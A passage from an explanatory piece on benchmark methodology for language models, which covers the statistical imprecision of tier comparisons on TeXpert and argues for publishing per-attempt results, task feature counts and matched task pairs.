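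Comparisons between tiers have the same problem. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o-mini on TeXpert was 16 points on Simple requests, 13 on Average and 10 on Hard. In log-odds, the lead was 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2. But GPT-4o passed only six Hard requests and GPT-4o-mini only two, so the 95% interval for the Hard log-odds figure runs from about −0.5 to 2.9. The results are too imprecise to tell whether GPT-4o's relative lead grew, shrank or stayed the same.

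### What a benchmark should publish

The most useful thing to publish is the result of every attempt, with the model version, the prompt and the verdict on each constraint. Other researchers can then estimate difficulties, add new models and look for tasks that weaker models pass more often than stronger ones do. Ge and colleagues note that many major agent benchmarks do not release results for each task. Repeating the tests is expensive because one agent's run through SWE-bench Verified costs about $350–500. Krsteski and Meyer's open collection of 415,470 results from 17 benchmarks shows that sharing results on a large scale is practical.

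Designers should also publish each task's feature values and the script that counts them. For TeXpert, the script should count the commands in one reference solution per request, so that the count does not depend on which model answered.

Neither of these can separate the effects of features that always rise together. That requires matched pairs of tasks that differ in only one feature. Suppose adding constraints without changing prompt length lowers a model's success rate by 15 percentage points, and its result differs between the two tasks in a quarter of the pairs. Detecting the effect with 80% power takes about 87 pairs, roughly twice the number of requests in TeXpert's Hard tier.
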